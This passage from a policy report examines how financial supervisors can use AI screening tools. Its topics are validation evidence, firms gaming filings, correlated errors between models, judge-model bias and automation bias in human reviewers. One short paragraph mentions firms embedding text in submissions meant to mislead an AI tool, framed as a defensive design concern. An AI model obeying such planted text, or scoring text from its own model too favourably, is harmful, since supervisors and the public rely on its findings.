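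Both projects used models built for transaction data, not language models like those frontier vendors sell. Progress on text doesn't show that a language model would beat a specialised model at sorting 308 million payments. A language model could more plausibly help afterwards, by gathering what is known about a flagged account for an investigator.

### Tests of language models

The best-known comparison between a language model and a supervisor's staff is out of date. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and its own employees summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. Later models are far more capable. ASIC's design is still worth copying, but no supervisor appears to have published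 a similar blind comparison with a current model.

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were good at detecting when a financial statement did not match the underlying transactions and rarely flagged correct statements as wrong, but were much worse at identifying the type of error. *AuditFraudBench* (June 2026) is a harder test. It uses real company reports, later corrections to them and SEC enforcement releases to test whether models can connect the figures with managers' explanations and known methods of fraud. Strong models, both closed and open-weight, showed limited ability to do this. Vendors have since released better models, so an authority should run such a test again before it relies on the result as evidence for or against a tool.

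*Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026) is the work closest to a supervisor's use of a frontier vendor's model. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to compare Additional Tier 1 bond prospectuses, one from each of ten large European banks, with the capital rules. These bonds are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble, and a clause that departs from the rules can prevent this. The model quoted passages that differed from the rules and classified each difference, for example as an omission or a contradiction.

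Because the model's answers vary, the researchers ran each comparison five times. The runs returned 576 differences, which came to 193 after merging duplicates. Of those 193, 56 appeared in only one run and 45 in all five. The researchers kept the 79 that appeared in at least four. Repetition is a sensible way to rank the differences, but a model can make the same mistake five times, and the 114 differences they dropped may include a real problem.

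They then tried the method on two banks where the wording had already caused disputes. Credit Suisse's prospectus had added a condition to the rule on when public support triggers a write-off, and its bondholders went to court after losing about 16.5 billion Swiss francs in 2023. At India's Yes Bank, a bond from 2013 required shareholders to take losses first, which the rules in force by 2020 no longer did. The model found both differences in all five runs. It did not report the same difference for two later Yes Bank bonds that followed the newer rules.

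The model might have memorized these cases from its training data, so the researchers removed names and dates, then rewrote the clauses so that the prospectus and the rule agreed. The finding disappeared, which shows that the model was responding to the text it was given. Any supervisor can run this check on a closed model.

The method found both known cases, which is encouraging, but that result is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 16%, and the researchers picked both cases because they were famous. A difference in wording also isn't necessarily misconduct. The 2013 Yes Bank bond, for example, complied with the rules when the bank issued it. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say that before routine use, authorities would need to test the method on documents that experts have assessed independently, to learn how often the highly ranked differences matter (precision) and how often the method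 finds the important ones (sensitivity). Neither figure is available yet.

British regulators have tried language models on live websites. The FCA ran a pilot in which a model played the part of different consumers and looked for "sludge", meaning obstacles such as a subscription that is needlessly hard to cancel. The DRCF (2026), a forum of four UK regulators, reports that the model could do many of these checks quickly, but interpreted webpages imperfectly, and people still had to verify its findings. Another DRCF member, the Competition and Markets Authority, used AI agents to go through online purchases and look for hidden charges. It opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others.

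The eight investigations are a real field result, and they concern conduct that would be tedious to check by hand. To judge the agents' precision, one would need to know how many businesses they flagged and how many of the investigations end in a proven breach. One would also need an estimate of how many of the 108 businesses the authority would have found through complaints. No financial supervisor appears to have published a trial comparing detection with and without a frontier vendor's model, so for now the claim that such models catch more misconduct rests on plausible reasoning and small demonstrations.

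### Speed and detection

Supervisors mostly report how much time a tool saves, because this is easy to measure. CONSOB's prototype for green bonds is often cited for cutting the review of a sustainability report from four hours to ten minutes. Paterlini, Nicolodi and colleagues (2025), in *Greenwashing alert system for EU green bonds*, took the four hours from an online reading-time calculator, for a report of 2,465 sentences. The ten minutes is how long the software takes to run on a desktop computer, so neither number comes from timing analysts at work. An analyst still has to read the sentences the software selects, which the researchers estimate takes an hour and a half for the 892 about the environment, or 12 minutes for the 127 that make an environmental claim.

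There is very little evidence that the prototype catches misleading claims. Paterlini and colleagues searched for cases of greenwashing and found 40, alleged or confirmed, but only two of the companies had issued green bonds in the period. They set the preliminary alerts after looking at the prototype's output for those two companies, so the cases can't serve as a test. Both cases are allegations, and in one, a whistleblower accused a bank of lending more to coal, oil and gas companies despite its climate promises. The prototype doesn't look at loan books.

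One of the proposed alerts counts the sustainability goals that an issuer declares for its bonds but does not discuss in its report. The bank that the whistleblower accused had at least three such gaps. In 2023, at least 27 other issuers would have reached the same number, and nobody knows how many of them had misled investors. Some may have presented the information in a chart, which the software can't read. Consob (2025) says that the prototype needs testing on a broader sample. The prototype runs on ClimateBERT and ESGBERT, small language models specialised in environmental text, so even more complete results would not carry over to a frontier vendor's model.

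CONSOB made a similar claim for earlier prototypes that helped check listing prospectuses and detect insider trading. National Technology News' *Italian watchdog harnesses AI for market supervision* reports CONSOB's statement that the algorithm takes three seconds to catch an error, while a human expert takes at least 20 minutes. That comparison is useful only if the algorithm and the expert catch the same errors.

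Saving time can still help analysts catch more misleading reports when there is a backlog. Suppose an analyst who reads whole reports spots 90% of the misleading ones. In a 40-hour week she can read ten reports in full, or only the environmental sentences in about 26. If misleading reports are equally common throughout the pile, she catches more with the quicker method as long as she spots more than about 35% of the misleading reports she checks. If there are only ten reports to review, she catches fewer with the quicker method unless she still spots 90%. An authority can measure the quicker method's detection rate in a few weeks by giving the same reports, including some it already knows to be misleading, to two groups of analysts, one with the tool and one without.

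## When firms adapt to the tool or use the same model

Validators test the tool on files that firms wrote without it in mind. Once a supervisor adopts the tool, firms may change what they submit, and some will use the same AI model themselves. A tool that tested well can then miss misconduct because a firm has reworded its filing until the model flags nothing. The firm's own compliance software may also miss the same problems as the supervisor's tool, so that neither side notices them.

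### Rewording a filing until it passes

A firm that can buy its supervisor's model can test drafts on it before submitting them. Its staff give the model a draft, ask what a supervisor would question, revise the draft and try again. This is often useful to everyone, because it helps the firm find and add missing disclosures. But a firm that wants to hide a problem can use the same method to remove only the wording that reveals it.

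Firms can greatly reduce a tool's sensitivity by revising a filing until a version passes. Suppose a tool flags 80% of misleading filings in validation, and each new version of a filing has an independent 20% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five versions and 89% for ten. The tool would then catch only about one in nine misleading filings from firms that try ten versions. This is close to a worst case, because some facts reveal a problem however the firm words them, and the firm has to guess the supervisor's instructions and alert threshold.

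A firm can also put text in a submission that is meant to mislead an AI tool but may look normal to a person. A supervisor should expect this in any document from outside the authority. The tool that reads submissions should not be able to close a case, change a record or send a message, and the authority's rules should treat such text as an attempt to mislead the authority.

### How companies changed their reports for machine readers

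The best evidence of adaptation comes from the reports that US listed companies file with the SEC. The machines that read these reports are mainly investors' programs looking for signals to trade on. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used the SEC's download logs to estimate how many machines read each company's reports. It counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or 78% of all downloads that year.

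The main analysis covers 324,607 annual and quarterly reports. Companies with more machine readers wrote reports that software could process more easily, for example with tables that a program can separate from the text. A one standard deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Downloads by people showed no such relationship. This kind of adaptation is harmless, and a supervisor would welcome it.

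The companies also changed their choice of words. In 2011, the researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became standard in software that measures the tone of a report. An older Harvard list covers words that are negative in general English. If companies were writing for the software, they would start to avoid the words on the new list but not those on the old one.

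Cao and colleagues found this pattern after 2011, when an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with about one fewer word from the new list per 1,000 words, from an average of about 16. The Harvard words showed no such decline. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed parallel trends. Across all companies, the words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement", "omitted" and "alleged", with drops of 10% to 35%. A supervisor's tool for finding signs of trouble would probably search for the same words.

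Companies that needed to raise money cut negative words more, while those at high risk of being sued cut them less. This suggests that penalties for misleading statements limit how much companies adapt.

The timing supports a causal reading, although some companies could have reacted before 2011 because the word list had circulated online since 2009. Companies also had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded, but the result held when Cao and colleagues accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. More importantly for a supervisor, the study counts words and does not show that any company concealed a fact.

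A modern language model can recognize synonyms, so swapping a few words should affect its ratings less. But companies seem to have adapted to language models too. After Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, companies with more shareholders that use AI reduced the share of sentences that a version of BERT classifies as negative, relative to other companies. Managers may even adapt their voices. In recordings of 43,462 conference calls, software rated vocal tone 0.28 standard deviations more positive for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads.

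Cao and colleagues report that the 2011 word list became worse at predicting share returns after it was published, though published predictors often weaken for other reasons. Their study concerns software that investors use, and a firm trying to avoid an examination might have a stronger or weaker motive to adapt. A supervisor can watch for a similar decline by checking each year whether its tool's scores still predict what examiners find.

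### Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models

The 2011 word list showed companies how software would judge them. Supervisors face the same problem when deciding how much to reveal about their own models. The fullest debate has been about the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which help determine how much capital large banks must hold.

Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. In a statement that appears in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they argue that the way the Fed ran its stress test violated due process and the law on how federal agencies make rules. The Fed's Board voted 6–1 for its October 2025 proposal to publish the stress test models annually, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025).

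Members of the Board explained their votes in separate papers, each titled *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Christopher Waller expected disclosure to improve accountability, build confidence that the process is fair and bring feedback that improves the models. Michelle Bowman stressed that the public would be able to comment on every model that determines a bank's hypothetical losses and revenues. Michael Barr dissented, predicting that disclosure would make the test weaker and less credible, partly because banks would game it, and that the test would become "an ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort".

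A bank can game a stress test without making any false statement. If the published model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, the bank can make more of those loans and fewer of the kind for which the model projects high losses. This lowers its measured risk while raising its true risk. Public comment could correct the model, but the comments are likely to be one-sided because banks have no incentive to report errors that lower their capital requirements.

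Barr's warning about ossification soon gained some support. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflect public feedback. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The delay shows that consultation can slow updates, though it may be a one-off effect of the change.

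On 30 September 2026 the Board adopted the final rules, again by 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve will seek comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao Yilong's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

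It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. The next downturn would provide evidence of gaming if losses exceed the models' projections mainly on the kinds of loans that banks made more of after the models became public.

Barr has also suggested separating the setting of capital levels from the test results as a compromise, according to *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Bao Yilong reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, likewise wants the stress test to be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. If the results did not automatically determine capital requirements, banks would gain less by gaming the test and have a weaker claim to see the models in advance.

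### How much to tell firms about an AI tool

The same reasoning applies to AI tools. A firm has a strong claim to know how a model works if the output directly determines what the firm must pay or how much capital it must hold, or if the authority wants to use the output as evidence. The claim is weaker if the output only prompts an examiner to investigate, since the firm loses only some time if the examiner finds nothing.

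Secrecy about the tool also has drawbacks. Honest firms can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about, and nobody outside the authority can find the tool's faults. Secrecy protects less than it seems to when the tool runs on a commercial model, because firms can buy the same model and guess at the rest. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), economists who study AI and financial stability, warn that AI lets firms optimise against existing regulations. Firms can do that using the published rules, even if they know nothing about the supervisor's tool.

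A supervisor could publish the rules that a screening tool checks, the kinds of data it uses and its measured error rates. It could withhold the thresholds, the exact instructions to the model and the test cases, which honest firms don't need in order to comply. An independent reviewer should see all of it, because outsiders can't scrutinize what is withheld. If a flag leads to a case, the firm should receive the passages and records that the authority relies on.

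### When two tools miss the same cases

Even firms that don't try to mislead the supervisor can weaken its oversight by using a similar model. Suppose a bank's compliance tool and the supervisor's tool each miss 20% of misconduct cases. If the misses are independent, both tools miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the supervisor's tool misses 60% of the cases that the bank's tool misses, both miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, three times as many.

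| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent misses | 60% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools find it | 640 | 720 |
| Only the bank's tool finds it | 160 | 80 |
| Only the supervisor's tool finds it | 160 | 80 |
| Both tools miss it | 40 | 120 |

The supervisor's tool finds 800 of the 1,000 cases in both columns, so an ordinary validation would give the same result for both. The columns differ in the 200 cases that the bank's tool misses, where the bank most needs someone else to look. The supervisor's tool finds 160 of these cases if the two tools' misses are independent, but only 80 if the misses are shared, a sensitivity of 40%.

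A supervisor can measure the overlap by running a copy of a common compliance product on its own test set. If each tool misses 80 of 400 known cases, both would miss about 16 of the same cases if their errors were independent, compared with 48 at the overlap in the example. The data controls for confidential test files also apply to the compliance product.

### How similar language models' errors are

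*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first set, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

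Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 60% in the invented example is how often one tool is wrong when the other is, so a supervisor can't use Kim and colleagues' 60% to calculate double misses. Their result does show that models from different companies are far from independent.

The study found that more accurate models make more similar errors. In the second set, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. By the study's regression estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. A supervisor that picks an accurate model from a different developer than its banks use may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

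Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a subset of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were again correlated. The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if employers had ranked applicants at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, because a poor candidate should do badly everywhere. But a similar pattern among supervisors would mean that some firms never reached the top of any authority's examination list.

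Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For a tool that only answers yes or no, the measure reduces to

*k* = (*observed* − *expected*) ÷ (1 − *expected*)

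where *observed* is the share of cases on which the tools are both right or both wrong, and *expected* is the share if their errors were independent. In the invented example, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With shared misses, the observed share is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, so *k* is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Independent tools score zero, and tools that always err together score one.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, which agrees with the result from Kim and colleagues.

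Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with searching a complaint file for mis-selling, and both tested models that vendors have since replaced. If the trend has continued, today's models will share more errors than the ones tested, but a supervisor would need to measure this on its own cases.

### Models that favour text like their own

Earlier research cited by Goel and colleagues found that language models tend to rate their own output more highly than other text. A supervisor's model could therefore grade a bank's report too favorably if the bank used the same model to draft it. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves this problem.

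The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so the researchers corrected for accuracy. Similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. In one case, a large model in the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

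Part of this bias can arise because a judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found the same inflated scores, and recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

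Neither experiment used compliance reports. A supervisor can run its own experiment with 50 past cases. The model behind its tool, a model from another developer and a person would each write up every case from the same facts. If the tool grades its own model's versions higher, the supervisor should not use those grades to rank firms, because a firm could improve its grade by choosing software that uses the same model.

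### When a shared model misjudges risk across the market

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics extends the concern from single cases to the whole financial system. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that if authorities rely on the same AI engine as the firms they oversee, they may see fragilities only after a crisis has begun. Danielsson's presentation *AI and financial stability* (2025) lists such monoculture as one of the four main ways AI creates risk for the system.

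Suppose a widely used model underestimates the risk of loans on office buildings. Banks that rely on it lend more, which pushes up office prices and keeps defaults low for a time. The new data then seem to confirm that the loans are safe. A supervisor that ranks banks with the same model gives low risk scores to the banks that are lending most. The shared error changes the market and affects many banks at once, whereas a missed complaint file harms the customers in that file.

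A bank and its supervisor may make different errors even with the same model, because they have different data and tasks. A supervisor receives confidential returns from every bank and can see when all of them are lending against offices, while each bank sees mainly its own loans. A bank may also use the model to price a loan, while the supervisor uses it to compare a filing with the rules. Different data can plausibly make their errors much less alike, but different prompts probably have less effect. Kim and colleagues cite research in which changing the prompt did not restore variety to a model's output, though that research did not test the detection of misconduct.

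Another reply is that the strongest model may still miss the fewest cases. Suppose the supervisor in the invented example switched to a weaker tool that misses 30% of cases but whose errors are independent of the bank's. The share of cases that both tools miss would fall from 12% to 6%, but the share that the supervisor's tool misses would rise from 20% to 30%. That rise matters if the bank ignores or hides what its own tool finds.

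The better choice therefore depends on how banks respond to their own alerts. If *u* is the share of detected cases that a bank fails to deal with, the number that neither the bank nor the supervisor deals with is 120 + 80*u* with the stronger tool and 60 + 240*u* with the weaker one. The weaker, independent tool is better when *u* is below 37.5%. A supervisor might prefer an independent tool for catching honest mistakes and the strongest available tool for catching deliberate fraud. In practice the weaker tool will do worse than these figures suggest, because its errors will overlap with the bank's to some extent.

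### Countermeasures and their costs

A second model from another developer can find some of the cases that the first one misses. Danielsson and Uthemann propose alternative engines trained on different data, and the studies of shared errors suggest that using different data matters more than using a different developer. A statistical model that analyses transactions may complement a language model better than a second language model would. With either kind of second model, the authority has to buy, secure and validate two tools, and examiners receive more false alarms. In the earlier example of 42,000 firms, if a second tool also flagged 5% of innocent firms, and the first tool had not flagged half of those, it would add about 1,040 false flags. An authority that can't check so many could use the second model only on high-risk firms that the first did not flag.

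Random human review works against both adaptation and shared error. A firm can't practise getting past an examiner it hasn't met, and examiners probably don't make the same mistakes as a model. Examiners have to read the original documents before they see the tool's result, or they may just accept it. As with random examinations, reviewers have to check hundreds of unflagged firms to find one guilty one, so a small programme serves mainly as a deterrent.

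Supervisors can also rotate their tests, changing some of the questions, thresholds or sampled products each year. The new stress-test rules do something similar for banks with large trading books. Bao Yilong reports that each bank will face two market shocks a year and that the one causing the larger loss will count, which makes it harder to prepare for a single scenario. With rotation, the authority has to validate each change, and results from different years become harder to compare. Firms may also complain that the standard keeps changing. Keeping a fixed core of questions and rotating the rest limits these problems, though firms can still prepare for the core.

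The most reliable protection against rewording is evidence that the firm did not write, such as payment records, exchange data, customers' complaints and other firms' reports. For example, the study of Brazil's central bank compared the ratings that different banks gave to the same borrowers. A bank that describes a weak borrower in reassuring language can't edit another bank's rating of that borrower. Outside evidence takes time to obtain and match, may require new legal powers, and exposes more people's data. It can also contain the same error as the firm's account, for example if every bank rated the borrower with the same model. Some misconduct, such as a sales manager's spoken instruction to mislead customers, leaves few traces outside the firm, so examiners still have to interview staff.

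## Keeping decisions with accountable staff

Most authorities that use AI promise that a person will make the final decision. The promise means little if that person approves whatever the tool recommends. Supervisors therefore have to give reviewers what they need to challenge the tool's output, and measure whether reviewers catch its errors.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to see the source evidence as well as the tool's summary, because she can't tell from the summary alone whether it has omitted a signed risk warning. She also needs time to read the evidence. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, an examiner with a quota of 30 cases a day would need 20 hours to review them all properly.

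The reviewer must also be able to disagree without penalty, including the small penalty of extra work. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a manager's signature, tired staff will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Asking for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects an output makes the effort more equal.

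Finally, the supervisor should track how often reviewers reject the tool's outputs. If validation found that 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 2%, they are missing at least four errors in five. A rejection rate close to 10% is less reassuring than it looks, though. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. Then

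rejection rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong (*e*), and reviewers catch 60% of those errors (*c*) but wrongly reject 5% of the correct outputs (*w*). The rejection rate is then 10.5%. But out of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the reviewers fix 60 errors, miss 40 and introduce 45 new ones, which leaves 85 errors. To learn *c* and *w*, the supervisor has to plant cases with known answers in the reviewers' ordinary work.

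### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when their own evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it mostly in medicine, aviation and the armed forces. None of the experiments described here involved bank examiners or financial investigators. Doctors are a reasonable substitute because they also draw conclusions from incomplete files, but the size of the effect could differ for financial staff.

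Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on the affected cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without the tool.

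A tool can also improve decisions overall while causing some new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Part of the gain may come from having a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without the tool.

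In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, compared with only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder anyway. But supervisors rely on the same feature, links to source pages, to protect staff from invented facts. An examiner can use a link to confirm that a passage exists, but the link can also make a wrong reading of the passage more convincing. Examiners should therefore look for documents that contradict the tool as well as opening the ones it cites.

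The physicians had recorded their own answers before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It is easy to adopt, but it evidently doesn't eliminate the problem.

AI advice can also cause more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research which found that people under heavy mental load are especially likely to skip their own checks.

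Professionals doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies of experts doing realistic work did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong advice less often than the general public. Examiners have more at stake than online workers, so the bias may be modest among them, and a supervisor can use its planted cases to check.

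### When staff treat a missing flag as a clean result

When an examiner acts on a wrong flag, the error usually leaves a trace, because the examiner asks the firm for documents, the firm objects, and the expected evidence doesn't turn up. If the tool misses a problem and staff rely on the absence of a flag, nobody requests documents or objects, and there is often no record that anyone made a decision. The rate at which staff reject the tool's outputs doesn't capture this error either, because there is no output to reject.

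Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how 259 clinicians in nine US states responded when a tool withheld some of its predictions. The tool, a conventional model rather than a language model, estimated whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to be wrong. The results cover only the conditions on which the tool was likely to be wrong.

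| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They seem to have taken the message to mean that the patient was fine, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. Among clinicians who had used similar tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only two points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the rest. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

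A missing flag, unlike a withheld prediction, can be evidence, and examiners need to know how strong it is. In the earlier example, 100 of the 500 firms with tips against them are guilty. The tool does not flag 400 of the firms, and 20 of those are guilty, so a missing flag lowers the chance of guilt from 20% to 5%. If staff close all 400 cases, they miss a fifth of the guilty firms. If the tip concerns bribery and the tool checks only for unsuitable sales, a missing flag is not evidence about the tip, and the chance stays at 20%.

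A green tick hides this difference. For each unflagged firm, the screen could list the kinds of misconduct the tool looked for, the data it received and any files it could not read. Staff who drop a case despite a tip or another reason for concern should write down why, so someone can review the decision later.

### Losing the skill to check

Staff who rarely do a task without an AI tool may get worse at it and so become less able to notice the tool's mistakes. The best-known evidence again comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did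 not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

No comparable study of financial supervisors appears to exist. The risk is probably greatest for new examiners, who learn what a bad loan file looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. A supervisor could have each examiner complete a few cases a year without the tool and compare the results with those of earlier years. New staff could work unaided for their first months. Both measures would reduce the time the tool saves.

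### When review adds more errors than it removes

People also make mistakes, and reviewing every output can cancel the gain from a tool. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians using a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

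The formula for the rejection rate helps explain this. Suppose a new version of the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, while reviewers are as good as before. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. Reviewers fix 30 of these and add about 48 errors, so the total rises to 68. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*)

which is about 7.7% here. As models improve, more tools will fall below that line unless reviewers improve too. The formula counts all errors equally, however, and a supervisor may accept several missed cases to avoid one false accusation.

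Review also takes staff time that many authorities don't have. Consultants from Cornerstone Research write in Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) that the SEC receives more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year. If AI sorted them and staff spent ten minutes checking each result, the checks would take 7,500 hours a year, the work of more than four full-time employees. The SEC's workforce shrank from 5,400 to 4,100 in 2025, according to Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025).

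A reasonable compromise is to have a person review every output that could lead to action against a firm, and a random sample of those that only sort paperwork, including cases the tool would set aside. The medical trials used written cases, which experts could score against an agreed standard, but a finding of misconduct often depends on whether a witness is believable or whether a trader meant to deceive. The law also requires a public authority to explain its conclusion.

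### Giving reasons that survive an appeal

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, must let a bank comment on its objections before it decides, give the bank access to the non-confidential parts of the file, and state its reasons. In the UK, the FCA must generally show the recipient of an enforcement notice the material it relied on and any other material it thinks might undermine the decision. If a tool flagged a broker in only two of five runs, the FCA may also have to disclose the three runs that didn't flag the broker.

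In the United States, courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency can't defend it later with new reasons. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC has had to bring securities fraud cases before a jury if it wants a financial penalty. The defendant can then demand documents and question the SEC's experts.

In a speech on 4 March 2026, the SEC's chairman said that the agency cannot bring an enforcement action solely because an algorithm has detected possible misconduct (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). He reasoned that an algorithm can find a pattern but cannot judge whether a witness is believable or what a person intended, and that this is unlikely to change soon. He also said that due process requires human involvement at every stage of the agency's risk assessment programme. Atkins was giving his own views, which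 do not bind the Commission, and he did not say how much other evidence an enforcement action would need.

The SEC's published rules for its own AI use are less developed. In *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, the agency's chief AI officer, Szczepanik (2025), describes a governance group, a form for identifying high-impact uses, and a plan for every division to certify its list of uses once a year. The SEC was still drafting an agency-wide AI risk framework and had not yet developed a process for checking that the minimum safeguards are in place. Szczepanik also notes that contractors typically own the products, so the SEC may have no access to the code or the models. The SEC's (2024) web page on its AI programme, last reviewed in October 2026, still presents the 2025 plan as current.

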